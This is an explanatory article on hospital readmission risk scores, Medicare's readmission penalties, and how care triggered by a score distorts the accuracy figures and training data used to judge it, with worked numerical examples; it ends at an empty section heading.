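# Hospital readmission scores and the feedback loop they create

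## What readmission scores are and how hospitals use them

A readmission score is a statistical model's estimate of the chance that a patient leaving hospital will soon be back. Hospitals calculate it from the patient's record, using details such as diagnoses, blood results and earlier admissions. Because staff time is short, they use the score to rank patients and decide who gets extra help after going home, such as a phone call, a check of their medicines or an early appointment with a doctor. This help is called the post-discharge programme, and staff offer it to patients whose score is above a set threshold.

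### What counts as a readmission

Readmission here means an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. American hospitals mostly take their definition from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance for people 65 and older and some disabled people. Under the rules in CMS's *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, some planned returns do not count, but other returns count whatever the diagnosis, even if the patient is admitted to a different acute care hospital. So a woman who goes home after treatment for heart failure and is admitted three weeks later with a broken hip counts as a heart failure readmission.

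Readmission rates vary with the type of patient. At the three hospitals of Duke University Health System in North Carolina, 10 to 12% of adult discharges in 2018 and 2019 were followed by a readmission, as were 14 to 17% of general medicine discharges, according to *Implementation and Continuous Monitoring of an Electronic Health Record Embedded Readmissions Clinical...* (Gallagher, Zhao and colleagues, 2020). Duke could see only returns to its own hospitals, so the true rates were somewhat higher. Among Medicare patients, nearly a quarter of stays for heart failure lead to a readmission, according to *The Effect of the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program on the Duration of Observation Stays* (Albritton, Belnap and Savitz, 2017).

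Better care could prevent only some of these readmissions. A phone call can help prevent a return when nobody explained a new tablet to the patient, but not when a cancer has spread. Gallagher and colleagues cite an estimate that about 27% of readmissions are preventable, and note that roughly half of readmitted patients have not seen a physician since they left the hospital. The 27% figure is uncertain because it depends on reviewers reading case notes and judging what better care would have done. When the Ottawa physician Carl van Walraven and colleagues reviewed 34 such studies in 2011, the estimates ranged from 5% to 79%. Albritton and colleagues cite research that found the strongest causes of readmission were largely outside the hospital's control, especially after the first seven days. About 11 of every 100 adults who leave a Duke hospital are readmitted, and if the 27% estimate is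 about right, better care could have prevented about three of those readmissions.

### Medicare's penalties

Much of the American interest in readmission scores is financial. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 created the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, and since October 2012 Medicare has cut its payments to hospitals with too many readmissions. The program covers six conditions and procedures: heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, coronary bypass surgery, and planned hip or knee replacement.

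For each of the six, CMS works out an excess readmission ratio (ERR). HFMA's *FY 2027 IPPS LTCH PPS Final Rule Summary* (2026), from an association of hospital finance managers, describes the method. A regression model estimates every patient's risk from age, illnesses and the like, and also estimates how much each hospital raises or lowers that risk. The top of the ratio is the number of readmissions to expect given this hospital's own performance; the bottom is the number to expect if an average hospital had treated the same patients. A ratio of 1.08 means 8% more readmissions than average. CMS then compares the ratio with the median of a peer group, made up of hospitals with a similar share of patients who have both Medicare and Medicaid, the insurance for people on low incomes. The penalty, as a fraction of payments, is

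$$P = \min\left(0.03,\; N\sum_{c}\frac{\text{payments for } c}{\text{all payments}}\times\max(\text{ERR}_c-\text{median}_c,\,0)\right)$$

where *c* runs over the six conditions and *N* is a multiplier, close to 1, that keeps the national total of penalties where it was before peer groups came in. The 0.03 is the ceiling: no hospital loses more than 3%.

A hypothetical hospital receives $100 million a year in base Medicare payments, 5% of them for heart failure. Its readmission ratio for heart failure is 1.08, its peers' median is 1.00, and it has no excess readmissions for other conditions. The penalty is 0.05 × 0.08, or 0.4%. Because CMS applies the cut to every base fee-for-service payment, the hospital loses $400,000. The 8% excess in readmissions costs Medicare much less, about $100,000, if a quarter of the hospital's $5 million worth of heart failure stays lead to a return and each return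 costs as much as the first stay. A hospital near its peers' median therefore has a strong reason to prevent even a few readmissions.

The rules changed for the current fiscal year, 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. CMS now counts patients in Medicare Advantage, the version of Medicare that private insurers run, and measures performance over two years instead of three, according to RISE's *CMS issues final rule for inpatient, long-term care hospitals*. CMS leaves payments for those patients out of its calculation of excess readmissions, according to the Kansas Hospital Association's *Current Report Articles*. Adding the patients nearly doubles the data, but one of the researchers in the University of Michigan's *Missing Medicare data alters hospital penalties, U-M study finds* warned that gaps in the insurers' records may make it harder to tell how well a hospital has done.

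Pifer Parduhn (2026) reported in *Medicare penalizes more hospitals for readmissions* that CMS is penalising 2,334 hospitals under these rules, or 80%, up from 78% the year before. The share is well above half because a hospital pays something if it is above its peers' median on any one of the six conditions, and few hospitals are below it on all of them. Most of the cuts are small. In August HFMA put the expected total at 0.48% of the penalised hospitals' payments. A seventh condition, sepsis, joins the list in fiscal 2030. Under the published timetable, a patient who leaves hospital in December 2026 first affects payments in October 2028.

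Hospitals can lower their measured readmission rate without improving patients' health. One way is to put a returning patient under observation, an outpatient billing category that does not count as a readmission even when the patient stays overnight in a hospital bed. Observation stays did become more common as readmissions fell, though Albritton and colleagues cite studies in which the rise was too small to account for the fall. They tested whether stays were longer just before the 30-day limit than just after it, as they should be if hospitals were stretching observation to avoid a penalty. Across 19,815 observation stays after heart failure at 419 hospitals between 2012 and 2015, they found no such difference overall. At hospitals that had not been penalized, stays were about an hour longer before the limit, but this difference disappeared in other reasonable models, so it is weak evidence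 of gaming. The evidence on diagnosis coding is stronger. The more illnesses a hospital records, the sicker its patients look and the higher its expected readmission rate, whether or not the hospital intends this. Christopher Ody and colleagues, writing in *Health Affairs* in 2019, showed that a new electronic claim format had let hospitals list more diagnoses at about the time the penalties were coming in, and that adjusting for this removed about half of the apparent improvement in readmissions.

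### Three scores

LACE is the simplest readmission score in common use, and a nurse can work it out on paper. Van Walraven's group published it in 2010. The letters stand for length of stay, acuity of admission (whether it was an emergency), comorbidities (the patient's other illnesses) and emergency department visits in the previous six months. The comorbidity part uses a version of the Charlson index, a standard list that gives each serious illness a weight. The total runs from 0 to 19, and many hospitals treat 10 or more as high risk.

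Suppose a 74-year-old woman comes in through the emergency department with worsening heart failure and goes home after five days. She also has diabetes without complications, and she visited the emergency department once four months earlier.

| Part of LACE | How the points work | Her points |
|---|---|---|
| Length of stay | 1 to 3 days: one point a day; 4–6 days: 4; 7–13 days: 5; 14 days or more: 7 | 4 |
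| Acuity | Emergency admission: 3 | 3 |
| Comorbidities | Charlson total of 1, 2 or 3: the same number of points; 4 or more: 5 | 3 (heart failure 2, diabetes 1) |
| Emergency visits | One point each, up to 4, leaving out the visit that led to this admission | 1 |
| Total | | 11 |

In the Canadian data that van Walraven's group used to develop LACE, patients with a score of 11 had about a 14% combined risk of death or unplanned readmission within 30 days. The score doesn't include a patient's age, whether they live alone, or whether they can afford their prescriptions.

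The HOSPITAL score, which Jacques Donzé and colleagues published in 2013, is also a points system. It runs from 0 to 13, and 7 or more counts as high risk. The name is a rough acronym of its inputs: haemoglobin at discharge, discharge from an oncology service, sodium level, any procedure during the stay, whether the admission was urgent (the "index type"), number of admissions in the past year, and length of stay. Donzé's group built it to predict potentially avoidable readmissions, a narrower target than LACE's.

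Epic, whose electronic record system many American hospitals use, supplies a readmission model inside that system. Gallagher and colleagues describe the first version, which Duke switched on in November 2017. It produces a score from 0 to 100 and recalculates it every four hours during the stay. Epic built the model from the records of four hospitals using LASSO regression, a technique that shrinks the weights of weak predictors and drops many of them. The inputs cover age, diagnoses, laboratory results, medicines, the types of order that doctors have placed, and past use of care. The exact variables and weights are a trade secret, so Duke could not publish them. Its team did mention one variable, whether the patient has ever had an order for an electrocardiogram. Nearly every inpatient at Duke has, so the variable can do little to distinguish patients there.

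### How accurate the scores are

The usual summary of accuracy is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who was readmitted had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who was not. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. *Development and Prospective Validation of a Machine Learning-Based Risk of Readmission Model* (Eckert, Nieves-Robbins and colleagues, 2019) reports an AUROC of 0.65 for LACE on 32,659 admissions from 2014 to 2016 at Madigan Army Medical Center, a military hospital near Tacoma. In about a third of such pairs, LACE ranked the wrong patient higher or gave both the same score. Epic's model scored between 0.716 and 0.760 at Duke's three hospitals in 2018 and 2019. The patients differed, so these figures alone are weak evidence that Epic's model is more accurate, but Gallagher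 and colleagues also cite a comparison in which Epic's model scored 0.69 to 0.74 and LACE 0.63 to 0.69.

Among Duke's general medicine patients, the group whose staff used the score, the AUROC was only 0.676 to 0.695. This is probably because patients on a general medicine ward are more alike, while a whole hospital has many patients whose risks are easy to tell apart, such as a fit patient in for minor surgery and a frail one with three chronic diseases.

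A model can also look more accurate on old records than it is in use. Eckert and colleagues used machine learning to build a model with 54 inputs for Madigan, and it scored 0.68 on past admissions. When the hospital ran it live in 2017, it scored 0.64. Only 152 of the 1,574 patients in the live test were readmitted, so chance could account for a drop of that size. The team then revised the model and reported 0.76, but again on past records.

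AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients. A hospital that wants to know how many patients will come back needs calibration, which means that predicted rates match observed rates. Of 100 patients scored at 30%, about 30 should return. Duke's team checked this with the calibration slope, which was close to 1. A slope below 1 would mean that the high predictions were too high and the low ones too low. But a model that overstated every patient's odds by the same factor would still have a slope of exactly 1, so a good slope does not show that the predictions are right on average.

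The positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who are readmitted, matters most to the staff who make the calls. At Duke it was 21.7 to 24.8%, about twice the rate among all patients. In rounded numbers, about 110 of every 1,000 discharges lead to readmission. If staff flag the 250 patients with the highest scores and 23% of them return, the flagged group accounts for about 58 of the readmissions. The other 52 occur among patients who weren't flagged, and staff call 192 patients who don't come back. If 27% of readmissions are preventable in this group too, about 16 of the 58 could be prevented.

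### From score to care

The ward team can act on a readmission score only if it arrives before the patient leaves. An earlier system at Duke produced its scores only after discharge. Scores calculated sooner are somewhat less accurate, because strong predictors such as length of stay are not yet complete. Updating the score during the stay, as Epic's model does, is a compromise between timeliness and accuracy.

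Duke's case managers, who arrange what patients need when they leave, estimated with clinicians that they could provide extra help for about 25% of discharges. The hospital therefore set its threshold for high risk at 21, the score that marked off the top quarter. Patients between 14 and 21 counted as medium risk. The team based the threshold on staff capacity rather than on its positive predictive value or the share of readmissions it would catch.

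The score then appears as a coloured column, red for high risk, in the patient lists that doctors and case managers work through each day. At Duke, they were expected to discuss every red patient before discharge. Gallagher and colleagues list the possible next steps as a referral to intensive case management, a pharmacist's check of the medicines, an appointment within seven days, and a phone call within 48 hours of going home. In Kaiser Permanente's Transitions Program in Northern California, a score also leads to phone calls and appointments.

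The woman with a LACE score of 11 might get all of this. Suppose the pharmacist notices that her old and new water tablets are the same drug under two names, and she isn't readmitted, which is the result hospitals hope for when they pay for a readmission score. Her record for those 30 days will then look like that of a patient who was never in danger, and anyone who later checks the score against it will count her as a false alarm. Duke's accuracy figures come from patients in this position, since staff there gave most of their help to people with high scores.

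## How care prompted by a score changes the data that judge it

The heart failure patient's score prompted the pharmacist's check, which kept her at home, so her record now counts as a wrong prediction. The hospital cannot record what would have happened without the check. If it trains its next model on the same records, the feedback loop will continue, and that model will rate patients like her as fairly low risk.

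The feedback loop occurs only if staff act on the score and the extra care, such as a phone call, changes whether the patient comes back. Otherwise, the score cannot affect its own accuracy figures. When the extra care works, the hospital can no longer observe the patient's untreated risk, which is the chance of readmission with usual care but without the post-discharge programme. Most people who ask whether a readmission score is right are asking about untreated risk.

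### An example with 10,000 patients

Suppose a hospital discharges 10,000 patients in a year. Its score flags 2,000 whose untreated risk of readmission is 30%, and leaves 8,000 unflagged, whose risk is 10%. The score predicts the risk in both groups exactly. With no programme, 600 flagged and 800 unflagged patients are readmitted, 1,400 in all.

Of the 2,000 flagged patients, 600 are readmitted, so the positive predictive value is 30%. Sensitivity, the share of all readmissions that occur among flagged patients, is 600 out of 1,400, or 43%. The observed-to-expected ratio, which is the number of readmissions that occurred divided by the number the score predicted, is 600/600, or 1, among flagged patients.

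The AUROC compares every patient who came back with every patient who did not. The flag ranks a pair correctly if it marks only the patient who came back. Many pairs tie because a flag has only two values, and each tie counts as half. The average over all pairs equals the mean of sensitivity and specificity, where specificity is the share of non-returning patients left unflagged. Here 7,200 of the 8,600 non-returning patients are unflagged, so specificity is 84% and the AUROC of the flag is (0.43 + 0.84)/2, or about 0.63.

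Now the hospital offers the programme to all 2,000 flagged patients, and it cuts their risk of readmission by a third, from 30% to 20%. This prevents 200 readmissions, because 400 of these patients return instead of 600. Nothing changes for the unflagged patients, so the hospital's total falls from 1,400 readmissions to 1,200.

The analyst's figures still get worse. Positive predictive value is now 400 out of 2,000, or 20%, and sensitivity is 400 out of 1,200, or 33%. Specificity falls to 7,200 out of 8,800, or 82%, and the AUROC falls to about 0.58. The observed-to-expected ratio among flagged patients is 400/600, or 0.67, so the score appears to overstate risk by half, even though its estimates of untreated risk are as good as before.

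The 1,600 flagged patients who stayed at home all look like false alarms. The programme prevented 200 of them from being readmitted and the other 1,400 would have stayed at home anyway, but the analyst cannot tell which are which. The same records could also come from a hospital where the programme did nothing and the score was wrong from the start, with a true risk of 20% in the flagged group. That hospital ought to fix its score and rethink its programme, while the one in the example ought to keep both.

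### Varying the programme

If *e* is the share of flagged readmissions that the programme prevents, the observed-to-expected ratio among the flagged is 1 − *e*, the positive predictive value is 30% × (1 − *e*), and

$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{600(1-e)}{600(1-e)+800}$$

A negative *e* means that the response to the flag brings more patients back.

| Effect on flagged patients | Flagged patients who return | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity | AUROC of the flag | Observed-to-expected ratio |
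|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 30% | 43% | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Risk falls by a tenth | 540 | 27% | 40% | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Risk falls by a third | 400 | 20% | 33% | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Risk falls by two-thirds | 200 | 10% | 20% | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Risk rises by a third | 800 | 40% | 50% | 0.68 | 1.33 |

If the programme has no effect, none of the figures change. If it lowers flagged patients' risk to 10%, the same as everyone else's, the flag's AUROC falls to 0.50, no better than chance. If it harms patients, the positive predictive value, sensitivity and AUROC all rise. In that case only the observed-to-expected ratio, at 1.33, suggests a problem, and an analyst could easily take it as a sign that the score underestimates risk.

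The figures depend on how many flagged patients the staff reach and how much the help does for each. Preventing half the readmissions among two-thirds of the flagged patients has the same effect on the table as preventing a third among all of them. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, varied both quantities in a simulation built on a published clinical model. They relabelled a random share of the flagged but untreated patients as treated, then changed a share of the bad outcomes in that group to good ones. The AUROC fell as the two shares approached 100%, though the model had not changed. They also proved that the negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who stay well, does not change if the score affects care only through its flags. In the worked example it is 90% throughout.

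That condition may fail on a real ward. Staff who spend their afternoons phoning flagged patients have less time for the others. If the risk among the 8,000 unflagged patients rose from 10% to 11% as a result, 80 more of them would be readmitted, and the programme would prevent a net 120 readmissions instead of 200.

### When steady accuracy is a bad sign

A prediction is self-defeating when people's response to it makes it less likely to come true, and self-fulfilling when their response makes it more likely. The prediction in the worked example is self-defeating, as hospitals hope a readmission score will be. Self-fulfilling predictions are more dangerous because the response to them makes them look more accurate on the usual checks.

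van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give less palliative radiotherapy, since the side effects are hard on dying patients. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour has been growing, and treats only the patients with the better outlook. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation. The centre now withholds treatment from the patients whom it would have helped and gives it to those whom it does not help. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner than before, as the model predicted they would, and its AUROC remains good.

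Doctors use some prognostic scores in roughly this way. van Amsterdam and colleagues give the example of small cell lung cancer, where scores such as the Manchester score are meant partly to spare patients with a poor outlook from aggressive treatment. They also ran numerical experiments to test whether harmful self-fulfilling predictions arise only under unusual conditions. Even among treatments that help patients on average, they found cases in which using the model harmed patients and its AUROC went up, sometimes by more than 0.1.

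Readmission programmes usually direct help to the patients at highest risk, which makes the harmful version less likely. The paper gives a rule for this arrangement. If nobody had the programme before the hospital introduced the score, a falling AUROC means the programme is helping and a rising one means it is doing harm. If everybody already had it, the meanings are reversed.

Suppose the hospital used to phone all 10,000 patients, and the calls cut every patient's risk by a third. Then 400 of the high-risk group and about 533 of the rest come back, and a flag that nobody acts on has an AUROC of 0.63. The hospital now adopts the score and stops phoning the 8,000 unflagged patients. Their risk goes back up to 10%, and 800 of them return. The AUROC drops to 0.58, and every other accuracy figure matches that of the successful programme in the table. But the hospital has 267 more readmissions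 than before, which nobody could discover from the accuracy figures alone. It may still have made a reasonable choice, since it makes 8,000 fewer phone calls.

Good calibration is not a reliable sign of success either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model's predictions match the observed rates both before and after staff start to act on it, then either staff treat every kind of patient as before, or the treatment has no effect on the kinds of patients for whom they changed it. In the worked example, if flagged patients still return at a rate of 30% after the programme starts, the programme has not helped them.

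For simplicity, the proofs assume that patients differ in only one yes-or-no characteristic, that the old policy was to treat everybody or nobody, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Real hospitals meet none of these conditions. If flagged patients became sicker over the year, so that their untreated risk rose from 30% to 45%, a programme that cut that risk by a third would bring it back to 30%. The score would look perfectly calibrated even though the programme was preventing 300 readmissions. Steady accuracy after launch is therefore a reason to investigate the programme, but it doesn't show by itself whether the programme works.

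### Other ways a score can shape its outcome

Readmission depends partly on a doctor's judgement. A patient who comes to the emergency department breathless but stable may be sent home with a new prescription or admitted, and the doctor who decides can often see the earlier score. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) lists several ways a readmission model could distort its own evaluation, one of which is that hospitals may be more willing to readmit emergency patients whom the model had already rated as high risk. Each such admission makes the score look more accurate. These admissions could also hide a programme's success. If phone calls cut the flagged patients' risk from 30% to 20%, and cautious emergency doctors then admitted enough borderline cases to bring the rate back to 30%, the score would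 look accurate and the programme would appear to have had no effect.

Feng and colleagues offer this as a possibility and do not report a hospital where it happened. A Welsh trial gives it some indirect support. *Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care* (Snooks, Bailey-Jones and colleagues, 2018) reports on PRISM, a model that estimates a person's risk of an emergency admission in the coming year. Thirty-two general practices with about 230,000 patients began using it in random order, while a separate scheme paid them to review the patients at highest risk. After statistical adjustment, emergency admissions rose by about 1% instead of falling as expected. The researchers suggested that family doctors had learned of unmet needs from the lists and become quicker to send patients to hospital.

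This evidence calls for some caution. In the adjusted analysis, which used logarithms to reduce the influence of a few very large values, the biggest rises were among the patients at highest risk. Yet the raw admission rate in the top risk group fell from 3.48 to 3.30 per patient per year, and the next group's rate also fell slightly. Snooks and colleagues measured PRISM's accuracy only before the practices started using it, so the trial cannot show whether the doctors' response made the model look better. The trial also counted all emergency admissions, not just those soon after discharge.

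A score can also change its own inputs. The HOSPITAL score counts recent admissions, and LACE counts recent emergency visits. If the pharmacist's check prevents an emergency visit and an admission in January for the woman with heart failure, both scores will be lower when she is next in hospital in April, even though her heart is no stronger. Patients may also respond to the score. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, imagine someone who knows that a high score brings extra help and so exaggerates their symptoms, or how little support they have at home, in the discharge interview. Feng's list adds patients who switch hospital systems because of how the model is used. A hospital that has data only on its own readmissions, as Duke did, would record these patients as not readmitted.

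Hospitals can also use a score to decide when to discharge a patient, which creates a feedback loop even without a post-discharge programme. For each patient, the hospital sees only the outcome that follows the length of stay it chose. Suppose a model wrongly estimates that patients of a certain kind are unsafe to discharge before day seven. If the hospital keeps them all for seven days, it never collects the outcomes of earlier discharges that would correct the mistake.

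Liu, Schechtman and colleagues (2026) simulated this process in *Learning through Capacity Awareness to Minimize Hospital Readmissions*, using patient records from a partner hospital to make the simulation realistic. When the simulated hospital discharged patients according to a risk threshold, models could stay biased through repeated retraining. The error was 24 to 25% smaller when the hospital instead discharged patients in order of priority until the ward was down to a target number of patients, because similar patients then stayed for different lengths of time depending on how busy the day was. Liu and colleagues did not observe the loop in the partner hospital itself.

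### Ordinary drift and confounding by indication

Drift is a change over time in patients, care or records that makes a model less accurate. Many of its causes have nothing to do with the model's use. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023) lists ageing populations, new treatments, changing standards of care and new ways of measuring and recording things, and treats the effect of using the model as a separate and particularly difficult case. Fybish and Susnjak call changes that come from outside exogenous and those caused by the model's use endogenous.

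The effect of a programme can look different in the figures from a general fall in risk. If the hospital had no programme but a mild winter cut every patient's risk by a third, the positive predictive value would drop to 20% and the observed-to-expected ratio among flagged patients to 0.67, exactly as in the worked example. But the ratio among unflagged patients would also drop to 0.67, while sensitivity would stay at 43% and the AUROC at 0.63, because everyone's risk would have fallen in proportion. The loop would produce a decline only in the flagged group. That pattern doesn't prove the loop is the cause, because a new heart failure drug that mostly helped the sickest patients would produce it too.

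Confounding by indication leads people to misjudge the programme rather than the score. It arises when staff choose patients for treatment because they are sicker, which makes the treatment look harmful or useless. In the worked example, 20% of patients in the programme return to hospital, compared with 10% of those outside it. Anyone who compares the groups directly will conclude that the programme doubles the risk, but it cut its patients' risk by a third, from 30% to 20%. If it had no effect, it would seem to triple the risk.

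This error can occur without a score, because doctors who pick out frail patients by eye will produce it too, and it occurs whether or not the treatment works. The loop, by contrast, distorts the accuracy figures only when the response to the score changes what happens to patients. A hospital can easily make both mistakes with the same data. It could conclude that its score has become inaccurate and its programme is dangerous in a year when the two together prevented 200 readmissions.

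### How the idea got its names

Feng and colleagues trace a related problem to work on "verification bias" in the 1980s. Doctors are more likely to order a biopsy, which settles whether a patient has a disease, after a positive screening test than after a negative one. Researchers who study only patients who had a biopsy therefore see mostly people who tested positive, and will misjudge how many cases the test misses. Unlike the screening result, which affects whether anyone learns if the patient has the disease, a readmission score can change the outcome itself.

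Chris Paxton, Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Suchi Saria described the medical version of this problem in a 2013 paper on the pitfalls of building models from electronic records. The records show how patients fared after treatment, so a model trained on them can rate patients as low-risk when they did well because doctors rescued them. This can happen without any earlier model, because doctors have always treated the patients who worried them most. A deployed score makes the problem worse by steering treatment towards the patients it flags. Researchers came to call this problem "confounding medical interventions".

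In a 2019 article whose title begins *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success*, Lenert, Matheny and Walsh argued that the better a model and its interventions are at improving outcomes, the faster the model will appear to degrade after launch. They also warned that refitting a model to new data, the standard remedy for drift, may not be the best response. In the worked example, a refitted model would give flagged patients a risk of 20%, which is correct only while they keep getting the programme.

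In 2020 the computer scientist Juan Perdomo and colleagues put the idea in a general form and called it performative prediction. The word comes from linguistics, where a performative statement is one that does something by being said, such as "I promise". Ordinary machine learning assumes that a model's errors come from a fixed population. Perdomo's group let the population depend on the model. If *θ* stands for the model's settings, *D*(*θ*) for the patients and outcomes that result once the model is in use, and *ℓ* for the size of its error on one patient *z*, the performative risk is

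$$PR(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

or the average error on the data that the model itself has helped to create.

The error for each patient is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, with a readmission counted as 1 and no readmission as 0. Across the 10,000 patients, the average error is 0.114 without a programme and 0.106 with the programme that cuts flagged risk by a third. The score improves slightly by this measure when the programme works because an event that happens 20% of the time is easier to predict than one that happens 30% of the time, but its AUROC and positive predictive value get worse. In the harmful case from the table, the average error rises to 0.122.

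A small performative risk does not guarantee that patients are doing well. If a model predicted with certainty that flagged patients would be readmitted, and the response to the flag sent them all back to hospital, all of its predictions for them would be correct.

Research on the subject has since grown quickly. Fybish and Susnjak reviewed 84 works on performative prediction and used readmission models as their running example of a self-defeating loop, which they call "self-negating". Their contrasting example is a model that predicts death in hospital. When it gives a patient a poor chance of survival, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies as predicted.

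Feng and colleagues object to the word "confounding" in the older medical name and prefer "interfering medical interventions". In statistics, a confounder affects both the treatment and the outcome, and so creates a misleading link between them. Frailty, for example, makes both a follow-up appointment and a readmission more likely. A score affects who gets the appointment, but it affects readmissions only through the care it prompts, so it is not strictly a confounder. The problem is that this care interferes with the outcome the analyst wanted to observe. Ansari and colleagues still used "confounding" in June 2026, so anyone searching the literature needs both terms.

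### Evidence from real readmissions

Most of the work described so far uses algebra or simulation. The algebra correctly shows that the accuracy figures must change if a programme prevents readmissions among flagged patients, but it doesn't show how much they change in real hospitals. The best way to find out would be to measure the same score's accuracy in two groups of similar patients, one of them chosen at random to get the extra care.

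*Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) reports on a trial of check-in calls after discharge at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's medical centre. The hospital randomly assigned 876 of 1,518 eligible patients to receive the calls and the other 642 to go without. Within 30 days, 124 (19.3%) of the patients without calls had an unplanned readmission to Michigan Medicine, compared with 152 (17.4%) of those with calls.

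The calls may have prevented some readmissions, but chance could easily produce a gap of two percentage points in a trial of this size. The figures are consistent with anything from a six-point reduction in the readmission rate to a two-point increase. Chen and colleagues also did not measure how much the calls had distorted either score, because they were studying whether Epic's model predicted readmission better than LACE and how to use the data from both groups to make that comparison.

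If the two-point gap is real, the calls prevented about a tenth of readmissions. In the table above, an effect of that size lowers the AUROC only from 0.63 to 0.62 and the positive predictive value from 30% to 27%. The worked example's cut of a third is larger than most hospitals should expect, and it exceeds the 27% of readmissions that are preventable according to the estimate cited at Duke. With a more realistic programme, an analyst could easily attribute the change to drift or an unlucky quarter. A trial would need about 12,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point gap like Michigan's.

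## Choosing what the score should predict

In the Michigan trial of check-in calls, 18.2% of all patients came back within 30 days, including 19.3% of those who got no calls and 17.4% of those who did. Any of these could be called "the risk of readmission", so a hospital that builds a score has to decide which one to predict. If it trains a model on past records, it gets the equivalent of the 18.2%, a blend of treated and untreated patients that depends on who got help in those years.

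### Three kinds of risk

In symbols, the three quantities are

$$P(Y=1\mid X),\qquad P(Y(0)=1\mid X),\qquad P(Y(1)=1\mid X)$$

*Y* is 1 if the patient is readmitted and 0 if not. *X* is all the information about the patient that the score uses, and the upright bar means "among patients with". *Y*(0) is the value *Y* would take without the post-discharge programme, and *Y*(1) is the value it would take with the programme. Statisticians call these potential outcomes. Every patient has both, but the hospital sees only one. The woman with heart failure was not readmitted after the pharmacist's check, so her *Y*(1) is 0 and her *Y*(0) is unknown.

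P(*Y*=1|*X*) is the risk of readmission under the hospital's current care. A manager needs this figure to plan beds or forecast a Medicare penalty, since both depend on the readmissions that actually occur.

When staff decide whom to help, they need to know the untreated risk, P(*Y*(0)=1|*X*). *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) points out that a patient whose untreated risk is low may not need treatment, whatever the treatment's effect.

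P(*Y*(1)=1|*X*) is a patient's risk of readmission if treated, and it helps staff judge whether the programme is enough. A patient with a 45% chance of coming back even after phone calls and an early appointment may need a longer stay or a nurse at home. Subtracting this risk from the untreated risk gives the programme's expected benefit, which a hospital can also use to choose patients.

In the example with 10,000 patients, the flagged group had a 30% risk of readmission if untreated and a 20% risk if treated. If staff have time to treat only half of the group, chosen at random, 25% will return, and a model trained on that year's records will predict 25% for every flagged patient. That is the right number for planning beds, but it is wrong for a nurse deciding whether to phone a patient, who needs to compare the 30% risk without a call to the 20% risk with one. If staff can reach everyone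 the following year, the 25% will be wrong for planning beds too, because only 20% will return.

### How past care misled a pneumonia model

Paxton's group pointed out that past care can mislead a model even when no score guided that care. The best-known case is a large American project from the mid-1990s that compared methods of predicting which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. On one dataset, a neural network reached an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted inputs.

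*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the project nevertheless decided against the neural network. Researchers had also built a less accurate system that produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent patients with both conditions straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The project needed to know how patients with asthma would fare at home, but the records only showed how they fared with intensive care, so a model trained on them could have led hospitals to send home some of the patients who most needed a bed.

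The neural network had surely learned the same pattern, but nobody could see it. The researchers knew ways to fix the asthma problem, such as retraining without asthma patients, but they worried that the network might contain other patterns of the same kind. Pregnant women, for example, might also get aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The project used logistic regression instead, where anyone could see and change the weight on asthma.

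Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom had died. They used a generalised additive model, which gives each input its own curve showing how much each value raises or lowers the risk, and adds the curves up. Their version also included terms for some pairs of inputs. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression, with an AUROC of 0.857 against 0.843, and a doctor could still check every curve by eye. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk of death. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original researchers had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care.

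An expert can repair such a model by removing the asthma curve or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. This prevents a dangerous error, but it doesn't supply the missing number. Removing the curve means assuming that asthma makes no difference, and redrawing it means guessing how much it makes. The explanation also depends on outside knowledge, since none of the model's 46 inputs records intensive care, and Van Geloven and colleagues describe the explanation only as likely.

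### The same problem in a readmission model

Caruana and colleagues also built a 30-day readmission model for a large hospital. They trained it on 195,901 patients from 2011 and 2012 and tested it on 100,823 from 2013. Of these patients, 8.91% were readmitted within 30 days. The model's AUROC was 0.783, about the same as that of the best black-box method they tried and higher than logistic regression's 0.752. The strongest predictors were counts of recent hospital visits. One patient with a predicted risk of 93% had been an inpatient 19 times in the past year.

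A few outpatient visits in the past year raised the predicted risk, but 100 to 200 lowered it. Many patients with that many visits were on dialysis and came in once or twice a week, and Caruana and colleagues attribute their lower risk to this regular care. The low score may be accurate as a forecast under current care, but a hospital that cut back the visits because of it would be repeating the asthma mistake.

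The pneumonia model had 56 terms and the readmission model has more than 4,000, so the paper looks at only the six terms that mattered most for each of three patients. Hospital staff could not realistically check thousands of curves for traces of past care. Caruana and colleagues stress that the model finds associations and human experts have to work out the causes.

### Ways to estimate untreated risk

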